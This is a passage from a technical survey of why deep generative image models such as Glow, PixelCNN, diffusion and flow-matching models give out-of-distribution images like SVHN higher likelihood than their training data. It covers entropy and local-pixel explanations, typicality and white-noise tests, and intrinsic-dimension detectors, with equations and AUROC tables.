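- It uses an expansion that is accurate only close to x₀, while real images lie far from the average image. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude.
- It assumes equal means. The means of CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by up to nearly 38 grey levels, out of 256, at some positions.
- It treats pixels as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same.
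- It leaves out how the shift in each layer depends on the rest of the image. A neural network computes that shift, and its curvature could change H. The claim that the result holds for any weights therefore seems too strong.

It also covers only constant-volume flows, while ordinary Glow, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders show the same inversion.

The assumption about correlation can reverse the answer. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 in the training data, with a correlation of 0.99, and a Gaussian model learns this exactly. Suppose other data has the same mean, but each pixel has half the variance and the two are uncorrelated. The model gives this data an average log-density about 24 nats lower than the training data, because the two pixels often differ by much more than they do in training. If we looked at each pixel separately, we would expect a higher likelihood.

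Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, raised this objection with a geometric example. A ball in the hole of a ring can have the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance along every axis, even though the two don't touch. They also showed that the image datasets are easy to separate. A flat boundary completely separates FashionMNIST from MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a network with three hidden units classified more than 95% of each set correctly using only 30 numbers per image.

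Just and Ghosal then tried density models that earlier comparisons had left out. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted to CIFAR-10, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0. So did masked autoregressive flows without convolutions, which predict each value from earlier ones. They concluded that the problem came from training and from the design of models such as Glow and PixelCNN++, and that SVHN does not overlap with CIFAR-10 at all.

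Their results are good evidence that inversion is not inevitable, even on the pair of datasets best known for it, but weaker evidence that better models would prevent it. Both masked flows gave CIFAR-10 test images lower likelihood than the plain Gaussian did, so they were poor density models. On FashionMNIST, a small masked flow had a test log-likelihood of 613 nats and an AUROC of 0.918 against MNIST. A much larger one reached 1,749 nats, but its AUROC fell to 0.735. A third, more flexible flow reached 1,906 nats but separated the two datasets no better than guessing.

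*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes the same conflict in a simple Gaussian model. The model started with a high likelihood, and detection improved steadily as the experimenters made the model worse by moving its covariance matrix towards the identity.

### Inversion in newer models

Diffusion and flow-matching models have largely replaced Glow and PixelCNN as image generators, but the inversion persists. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still gives SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained separate flow-matching models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, and used log-likelihood as a baseline for their own detector. The table compares their results with those from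 2018.

| Trained on | Outliers | Model | AUROC of log-likelihood | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Flow matching | 0.105 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Glow | 0.756 | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Flow matching | 0.496 | Bomatter and colleagues |
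| CelebA | SVHN | Flow matching | 0.179 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Flow matching | 0.728 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Flow matching | 0.980 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| SVHN | CelebA | Flow matching | 0.999 | Bomatter and colleagues |

The SVHN results agree closely across three kinds of model and eight years. The model trained on SVHN detects unfamiliar images almost perfectly, so someone who had tested only that model would have concluded that likelihood works.

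The two results for CelebA under a CIFAR-10 model agree much less, perhaps partly because researchers resize the images differently. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its designers enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them, and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones.

The failure is just as clear among the images with the lowest likelihood, where a cautious user would set the threshold. Bomatter and colleagues pooled the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with the 26,032 of SVHN and picked out the 150 with the lowest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model. All 150 came from CIFAR-10, so a detector that flagged only those images would have raised 150 false alarms and missed every SVHN house number.

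SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in many ways at once. Bomatter and colleagues also tested the model on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 test photographs without changing their subjects. Likelihood detected all four kinds of random noise with AUROCs of 1.00, and frost fairly well, at 0.81. But for eight of the 19 kinds, it ranked the damaged photographs as more normal than the originals. Reduced contrast scored 0.19, Gaussian blur and zoom blur 0.20, and fog 0.33. The variance account predicts the contrast result, since lowering contrast pulls pixel values together much as the greying test did. The average AUROC was 0.59 over all 19 kinds, and 0.48 without the four kinds of noise.

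## Why do simpler images receive higher likelihood?

Blur and low contrast remove detail from a photograph, and both tended to raise its likelihood in the tests by Bomatter and colleagues. Images of house numbers also have less detail than photographs of animals and vehicles. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the higher likelihood of simpler images. One is that models mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in every kind of picture. The other is that varied data has higher entropy, and therefore a lower average log-likelihood even under an exact model.

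The effect also appears within a single dataset. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by their estimated density under several networks. Images with smooth backgrounds and large areas of one colour ranked highest, and busy, textured images ranked lowest. They compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between PixelCNN++ and a diffusion model was 0.89, although the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet. The PixelCNN++ ranking also had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG file size, smallest first.

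Lu and colleagues then retrained Glow on only the tenth of the training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex ones. The new ranking correlated with the original at 1.00 to two decimals. Even when they trained Glow on a single complex photograph, its ranking correlated with the original at 0.84 to 0.89. So the preference for simple images can't be explained just by a large number of them in the training data. One network, DINOv2, did not fit the pattern. It produces image features and has no likelihood of its own, so Lu and colleagues estimated its density indirectly. They suspect that CIFAR-10's low resolution caused the mismatch. They don't claim to know why the preference is so widespread. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the preference in rectified flow, a form of flow matching.

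### What a flow learns about pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the coupling layers of Real NVP and Glow, which use an unchanged part of the image, x_a, to shift and scale the rest, x_b:

$$y_b = \big(x_b + t(x_a)\big)\odot \exp\big(s(x_a)\big)$$

A neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s. The layer's volume term is the sum of the values in s, so a larger s adds more to the log-likelihood. But a larger s also magnifies x_b + t, and large values are improbable under the Gaussian at the end of the flow. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only where −t is a good prediction of x_b.

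We can calculate how prediction error affects likelihood in a single layer that feeds directly into a standard Gaussian. If the prediction error has variance v, the best log-scale is −½ log v, and the average log-likelihood per value is −½ log v plus a constant. Halving the typical error therefore raises the average by log 2 nats, or one bit. SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by 1.075 bits per dimension, which is roughly what we would expect if the typical prediction error were half as large on SVHN's house numbers.

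Many coupling layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel in a smooth image has visible neighbours of nearly the same colour and is easy to predict. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small Real NVP on FashionMNIST and found that it also predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well. The log-scale was largest in plain backgrounds, where the network only had to predict black for pixels surrounded by black.

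They then made each layer predict the whole top or bottom half of the image from the other half, so that it could no longer rely on neighbouring pixels. The first layer did this badly. The second and third layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, which a network trained on clothing can't work out from half the picture. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

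Making both shortcuts harder to use improved detection. With a pattern of masks that sends information through several layers before it can return to the same part of the image, FashionMNIST had a higher average likelihood than MNIST. Narrowing a layer of the network that computes s and t to 10 or 50 numbers had the same effect, and the likelihood of FashionMNIST stayed about the same. Neither change was enough for a flow trained on CelebA, which still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihood than faces.

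Lack of capacity does not explain why flows give simpler images higher likelihood. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, the flows separated the two clearly. But a flow trained this way to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

Maximum likelihood alone does not determine how much density a model assigns to outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of outliers, there is another density that agrees with it on every training example and is arbitrarily high on the outliers. The extra mass comes from regions without training examples. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the model's design and the training procedure determine which kind of solution the model learns.

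Real NVP detected outliers much better when trained on more meaningful features than pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained it on the 1,792 features that EfficientNet, an object-recognition network, computes for each image. The AUROC rose from 0.060 to 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.063 to almost 1 for CelebA against SVHN. The feature vectors are more than half as long as the original images, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels.

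### Features common to all photographs

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested how much of the likelihood comes from such local relations. They began with a crude score. They took the difference between each pixel and the mean of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, looked up how common that difference was in a histogram, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. This score ranked SVHN and CIFAR-10 images much as Glow did, with a correlation above 0.83. The correlation was above 0.95 for a Glow model restricted to separate patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

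The choice of training data had little effect on the ranking of images by likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny, a large and very varied collection of small web images. The rankings from any two of these models correlated above 0.96. The Tiny model also scored 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, almost as good as the 3.40 of the model trained on CIFAR-10.

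This helps explain why detection works in one direction and fails in the other. Based on the AUROCs that Kirichenko and colleagues report, a random SVHN image has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image 99.1% of the time under a Glow trained on SVHN, and 94.5% of the time under one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the SVHN model's success at detecting CIFAR-10 images therefore comes from an ordering that the CIFAR-10 model shares.

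Schirrmeister and colleagues also separated local texture from content. Fourier analysis breaks an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks much more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the other image.

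The part of Glow's likelihood that depends on content is small but useful. Glow processes an image in three stages, and its log-likelihood is the sum of their contributions. The last stage works on a coarse 4 by 4 grid and captures more of the overall shape. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the last stage's contribution alone detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.088 for the full log-likelihood. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like those of CIFAR-10, using the last contribution alone raised the AUROC only from 0.517 to 0.600.

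Most of this evidence comes from flows, but *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) reports the same for autoregressive models. It compares a full PixelCNN with a version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. Samples from the local version have plausible texture but depict nothing recognisable.

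| Test images, in bits per dimension | Full PixelCNN | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (training source) | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

What the full model learned beyond this small window improved its log-likelihood by 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and not at all on SVHN. This favors the familiar images by about 400 bits each, but SVHN's lead over CIFAR-10 is nearly eight times as large.

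### Entropy

The entropy explanation needs no assumptions about what networks learn. The identity behind maximum likelihood holds for test images from any distribution q, not just the training distribution p*. If p is the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Training can ignore the entropy, but an outlier detector compares images from different sources, and their entropies differ. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out, the OOD source has the higher average log-likelihood exactly when

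$$H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

If the model is exact, the last term is zero. An OOD source then receives a higher average log-likelihood than the training data whenever its entropy is lower by more than KL(q||p).

The identity splits into two parts the 768 nats by which data with half the variance beat a standard Gaussian's own samples in D = 3,072 dimensions. With p* = N(0, I), learned exactly, and q = N(0, 0.5 I), the parts are

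$$H(p^*) - H(q) = \frac{D}{2}\log 2 \approx 1065, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{D}{2}\,(0.5 - 1 + \log 2) \approx 297$$

The OOD data's lower entropy raises their average log-likelihood by about 1,065 nats, while their mismatch with the model lowers it by only about 297. Their average log-likelihood is therefore higher than that of the in-distribution data, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

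Even if OOD inputs have higher likelihood on average, the two groups could overlap a lot. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound this overlap. If the log-likelihood of a random OOD input minus that of a random normal input has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², the difference is positive with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, μ is 768 and σ² is 1,536 + 384 = 1,920, so the OOD input has the higher likelihood in at least 99.6% of pairs, and the AUROC is below 0.004.

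### How the two explanations fit together

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropy and KL divergence terms on real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. We can compare them roughly using the scores that Nalisnick and colleagues published. On SVHN, the KL divergence is 0.332 bits per dimension higher for the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 than for the one trained on SVHN. If each model has about the same KL divergence on its own data, we can estimate the difference in entropy by subtracting the models' scores on their own test images. This gives 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.407 bits per dimension, more than four times the difference in KL divergence.

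In these figures, entropy accounts for SVHN's large advantage, and the features shared by all photographs explain why the penalty for unfamiliarity, KL(SVHN||model), is small. That penalty could be arbitrarily large for a model that had learned what CIFAR-10 photographs depict. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede something close to this. If the true distributions of the two datasets do not overlap, an exact model of CIFAR-10 would have an infinite KL divergence from SVHN, and SVHN's average log-likelihood would be minus infinity. Real models come nowhere near that result, so poor fit is probably part of the cause.

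Entropy alone also can't explain why a change of architecture should matter. Schirrmeister and colleagues built a version of Glow without convolutions, the small filters that process every part of an image in the same way. Trained on FashionMNIST, it detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.15 for the ordinary version. The datasets and their entropies were the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from how the model fits them. (As a density model it was much worse, with 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.)

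### Changing the entropy with noise

If low entropy is what raises the likelihood of SVHN, adding random noise to the house numbers should lower it again. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tried this with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of little more than 0.01, or two to three grey levels out of 256, was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1. They also show that the entropy of the noisy images q′ is at least

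$$H(q') \ge \frac{D}{2}\log\Big(e^{2H(q)/D} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\Big)$$

In practice, noise can't be added only to the outliers, because no one knows in advance which images they are. Kim and Yoon therefore use a second network, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, to compare each test image with the training images. The less an image resembles its closest match, the more noise they add before computing its likelihood under the flow. With a flow called ResFlow, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992.

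Kim and Yoon then replaced the test image with pure noise, again using the ResNet's similarity score to set the noise's strength. The AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.995 for the similarity score alone. On this pair of datasets, the detection comes from the ResNet, and the flow only converts the amount of noise into a likelihood. They conclude that entropy matters more than meaning in a flow's likelihood.

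The experiments show that a little noise strongly affects likelihood, whatever the image depicts. They are weaker evidence that entropy is the cause, because noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so the explanation from local features predicts the same result. Noise can change the KL term in the identity as well as the entropy, and Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they do not control the KL term. One of their own tests, which used pure noise of varying strength as the outliers, further weakens the case for entropy. A model trained on CelebA began to detect the noise at about the same strength as one trained on SVHN, and at a lower strength than one trained on CIFAR-10, although Kim and Yoon regard the entropy of CelebA as comparable to that of CIFAR-10.

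### The choice of prior

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, partly blame the prior, the simple distribution that a flow or variational autoencoder uses for its codes. The prior is usually a Gaussian with a single peak, whereas image datasets often form clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A continuous, invertible map can't split one peak into two fully separate clusters, so it leaves some density between them, where outliers can fall.

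They demonstrated this on points in a plane that form two clusters, with outliers placed in the gap. Under a flow with the usual prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for normal points and −4.87 for outliers. With a two-peaked prior, the average for outliers dropped to −40.11. The same change also worked for Glow trained on FashionMNIST images of trousers and sneakers, lowering its average log-likelihood for MNIST digits from −1,372 to −2,680. Training with the usual prior on trousers alone or sneakers alone lowered it only to −1,792 and −1,595 respectively, so the benefit did not come just from giving each peak simpler data.

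Even one class of CIFAR-10 was too diverse for the method, so Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. SVHN's likelihood fell, but the effect was small for Glow. The prior can't be the common cause of the inversion, because PixelCNN has no such prior and still gives SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

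## How can images be likely under a model that never generates them?

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its training images, but it never generates images that look like house numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that this may help explain why Bishop's threshold fails. Likelihood is a density, but how often a model generates a kind of image depends on probability mass, and a high-density region can have too little volume to contain much mass.

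### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Take a standard Gaussian with one dimension for each colour value of a 32 by 32 image, so D = 3,072. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

which is highest at the origin. For a random sample, the squared distance from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values. It averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. A typical sample therefore has a log-density about 1,536 nats below that of the origin, give or take 39. It lies about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58.

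Samples almost never fall in the densest region because it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2 to the power 3,072. Within 27.7 of the center, half the usual distance of a sample, the log-density is at least 1,152 nats higher than at a typical sample, but the chance that a sample falls there is below 10 to the power −424.

A tiny ball around the origin still holds more mass than a ball of the same size around a typical sample. The shell at radius 55 holds nearly all the mass only because it has room for far more such balls.

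Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that image models behave similarly. Their earlier model of FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw it generate one.

We can also bound how often the CIFAR-10 model would generate house numbers, because the Glow trained on SVHN gave them about 1,000 bits more log-likelihood on average. Let r be the density of the SVHN model, p the density of the CIFAR-10 model, and S the set of all images for which r is at least 2 to the power 500 times p. Then

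$$\int_S p(x)\,dx \;\le\; 2^{-500}\int_S r(x)\,dx \;\le\; 2^{-500}$$

because r can't integrate to more than 1. S probably includes most house numbers, and the CIFAR-10 model generates a member of S less than once in 10 to the power 150 samples.

### The densest images of a diffusion model

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. Their sampler starts from noise, then at a chosen noise level drops the random part and follows a deterministic equation towards an approximate peak of the density. Switching early tends to produce a blank image, and switching late a blurry photograph. Switching in between produces something like a cartoon, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, they compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels,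 and no ordinary sample had a higher density.

Blurring photographs of faces also raised their likelihood every time, and stronger blur raised it more. Over 1,344 images, likelihood followed the size of the compressed PNG file with a correlation of 97%, with smaller files getting higher likelihood. (Six in seven of those images were artificially blurred, which probably strengthens the correlation.)

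### The typicality test

If samples come from a shell, an outlier detector could check whether an input lies in the shell. The general name for such a region is the typical set. It contains the inputs whose negative log-density is within some small distance ε of its average, the entropy H(p) of the model:

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H(p)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

For the standard Gaussian, the left side is half the absolute difference between D and the squared distance from the origin. With ε = 100 nats and D = 3,072, the typical set is the shell between radii 53.6 and 57.2, which contains about 99% of samples. At the origin the left side is 1,536, far more than ε, so the origin is well outside the typical set.

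Nobody can work out the shape of this set for a neural network, but checking whether an input belongs to it takes only the input's likelihood and an estimate of the entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of M images that all come from the same source:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images, and use the result as the estimate of entropy.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M images, with replacement, from normal images held out of training.
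3. For each batch, compute the average negative log-likelihood and its distance from the entropy estimate.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those distances.
5. Flag a new batch if its own distance is above the threshold.

Averaging over the model's own samples is closer to the definition of entropy, but it worked worse. The test then missed an entire outlier set that the version using training images caught every time in batches of 25.

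The test measures distance in either direction, so it flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. In the 2018 Glow scores, the average for CIFAR-10 test images was 0.08 bits per dimension away from the training average, compared with 1.00 for SVHN, 2.80 for a flat grey image and 12.39 for random noise. A threshold that flagged only low likelihoods would catch the noise but miss SVHN and the grey image, whose likelihoods are too high.

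The table gives the share of outlier batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow. NotMNIST is a set of letters in varied typefaces. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of normal batches.

| Trained on | Outliers | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
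| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging removes the variation between individual images and leaves the difference between the two sources. This suits someone who monitors a steady stream of images from one camera, but not someone who has to judge a single photograph.

### When the likelihoods overlap

Comparing average log-likelihoods can't detect outliers, however large the batch, if their expected log-likelihood under the model equals that of the model's own samples. This is the case when the outliers' lower entropy exactly offsets their poor fit to the model, that is, when H(q) + KL(q||p) = H(p), where q is the distribution of the outliers and p is the model.

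Nalisnick and colleagues found that, under a Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value, and the CIFAR-10 images were closer to the entropy estimate than the held-out faces. No threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images and keep the faces. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches, even with 25 images in each, while a variational autoencoder flagged 99% of batches of two. So whether the likelihoods of two datasets overlap depends on the model as well as the data.

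For single images, overlap can make the test worse than guessing. Suppose the log-likelihoods of normal images and outliers both follow bell curves with the same centre, but the outliers have half the spread. The outliers are then usually closer to the average than the normal images are, so the two-sided test has an AUROC of about 0.30. Bomatter and colleagues found a milder case with their flow-matching model of CIFAR-10. The single-image test had an AUROC of 0.790 against SVHN but only 0.421 against CelebA, whose likelihoods are more concentrated. The test also flagged CIFAR-10's own photographs with plain backgrounds, because their likelihood was unusually high.

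The shell picture also works poorly for the noise vectors inside a flow. If a flow maps images to a standard Gaussian, one could check whether an image's noise vector lies near radius √D. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a version of this check on batches of 25 images. It flagged 35% of SVHN batches under the CIFAR-10 model and no MNIST batches under the FashionMNIST model. The check ignores the flow's volume term, which raised SVHN's likelihood in the 2018 experiments.

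### Testing for leftover patterns

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, accept that dense regions and typical sets can differ, but doubt that the standard test captures what is typical. The theorems that guarantee a narrow range of log-densities cover special cases, such as long sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout, and photographs don't clearly belong to any of them.

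Checking the radius also misses obvious patterns. Wang and colleagues describe a noise vector that alternates between two numbers whose squares add up to 2. Its squared length is exactly D, so it passes the test, although random noise would never look like that.

They therefore test for the pattern itself. They subtract an autoregressive model's prediction from each colour value and divide by the usual size of the error. If the predictions are good, the remaining errors should be uncorrelated, a property known as white noise. On an unfamiliar image the model leaves some structure unexplained, so errors in nearby places tend to resemble each other. The Box–Pierce statistic, which comes from the study of time series, adds up the squared correlations:

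$$Q = D\sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

Here ρ̂_l is the correlation between errors that are l positions apart. Wang and colleagues used only the 12 multiples of 96 up to 1,200, which compare a colour value with those 1 to 12 rows directly above it. White noise therefore gives a Q of about 12, while a correlation of 0.2 at one of these distances adds about 123. The test needs only the model's average predictions to be right, which is a weaker requirement than an accurate density.

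They compared the white-noise test with one-sided and two-sided likelihood tests on single images. They also ran all three tests with a plain Gaussian model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The table shows AUROCs.

| Trained on | Outliers | Deep model: one-sided | Two-sided | White noise | Gaussian: one-sided | Two-sided | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
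| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The Gaussian shows the same inversion as the deep models, so Wang and colleagues argue that the inversion is not good evidence that deep models are defective. Their result contradicts that of Just and Ghosal, whose Gaussian separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly by likelihood. Preprocessing may explain the discrepancy, because a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix is very sensitive to the directions in which the data hardly vary, and a little noise or resizing can change those a lot.

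The success of such a simple model also casts doubt on the benchmarks. If correlations between pixels are enough to tell the datasets apart, a detector can do well without learning anything about what the pictures show. Wang and colleagues built a harder test by removing from CIFAR-100 every class that resembles one in CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++, one-sided likelihood scored 0.49, the two-sided test 0.57 and the white-noise test 0.58. The white-noise test reached 0.84 when they applied it to the parts of the images that a variational autoencoder failed to reconstruct. On synthetic images with similar backgrounds, the white-noise test lost its general advantage, and plain likelihood did comparatively well.

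They also questioned whether a good model should give outliers low likelihood. Energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density, sometimes give SVHN lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. To check whether this is an improvement, they trained an energy-based model and a PixelCNN++ on 80,000 images generated by a variational autoencoder, whose density they could estimate. They made outliers by setting half of the autoencoder's code to zero, which moves the code towards the densest part of its Gaussian. The autoencoder gave these outliers clearly higher density than normal images. The energy-based model separated the two much less than it should have, so a low likelihood for outliers can be an error.

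### Thin regions of high density

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) instead find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The true density of CIFAR-10 would then be about zero on house numbers. A model could still give them a high density but almost no probability mass if they lie on a very thin region.

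Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, far apart. The first has weight 1 − δ and is shaped like a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and ε in the third. The second has weight δ and is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The peak densities are

$$p(\mu_{\text{sheet}}) \approx \frac{1-\delta}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma^2\varepsilon}, \qquad p(\mu_{\text{thread}}) \approx \frac{\delta}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2}$$

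The thread is denser than the sheet whenever ε is smaller than σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the thread is 1,000 times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the dimension of the surface, or manifold, on which it lies. It is one for a point on a thread and two for a point on a sheet, even in three-dimensional space. For a model, it is roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from the point and stay in a dense region. It also describes how fast the probability mass in a small ball around the point grows with the ball's radius. Doubling the radius about doubles the mass on a thread and quadruples it on a sheet. Simple images plausibly have a lower local intrinsic dimension than complicated ones, which would explain why the inversion appears when the outliers are simpler than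 the training data but not when they are more complicated.

A region's thinness explains how it can have high density yet little probability mass, but not why a model trained on images of animals and vehicles would place such a region where the house-number images are. To explain the placement, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows learn local pixel patterns common to most images.

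### Estimating the dimension and setting two thresholds

For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the noise vector change the image. Each of its singular values is the amount the flow stretches in one direction. Directions with values near zero barely change the image, so they estimate the dimension by counting the singular values above a cutoff τ.

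A diffusion model needs another method. The model learns which way to move a noisy image to make it more probable, and for a slightly noisy image this direction points straight back to the manifold. Kamkari and colleagues make more slightly noisy copies of an image than the image has colour values, then count the independent directions that the model's corrections span. These directions lead off the manifold, so subtracting their number from D gives the manifold's dimension.

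They choose the cutoff without using any outliers, by matching the average estimate on 80 training images to a standard estimate based on nearest neighbours. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, this gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 for a fixed, very small cutoff.

The detector then applies one threshold to likelihood and another to intrinsic dimension, and flags any image that falls below either. The table compares this detector with one that uses likelihood alone.

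| Trained on | Outliers | Flow: likelihood | Flow: two thresholds | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
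| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These AUROCs are somewhat generous. Two thresholds don't give a single curve, so Kamkari and colleagues take the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves at each false-alarm rate. Finding the best pair requires knowing which images are outliers. In the four cases where they also report intrinsic dimension alone, the combined AUROC equals the better of the AUROCs for dimension alone and likelihood alone, to three decimals. For the flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, for example, dimension alone scores 0.014 and likelihood alone scores 0.987. In practice, a user would have to fix both thresholds in advance and divide the allowed false alarms between them.

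The results fit the geometric explanation but don't prove it, since intrinsic dimension could also work simply because it measures how complicated an image is. Either explanation could account for the weak results for CelebA and CIFAR-100. Kamkari and colleagues also tried another measure of how sharply the density peaks, the size of its gradient, but for the CIFAR-10 flow it raised the AUROC against SVHN only to 0.722.

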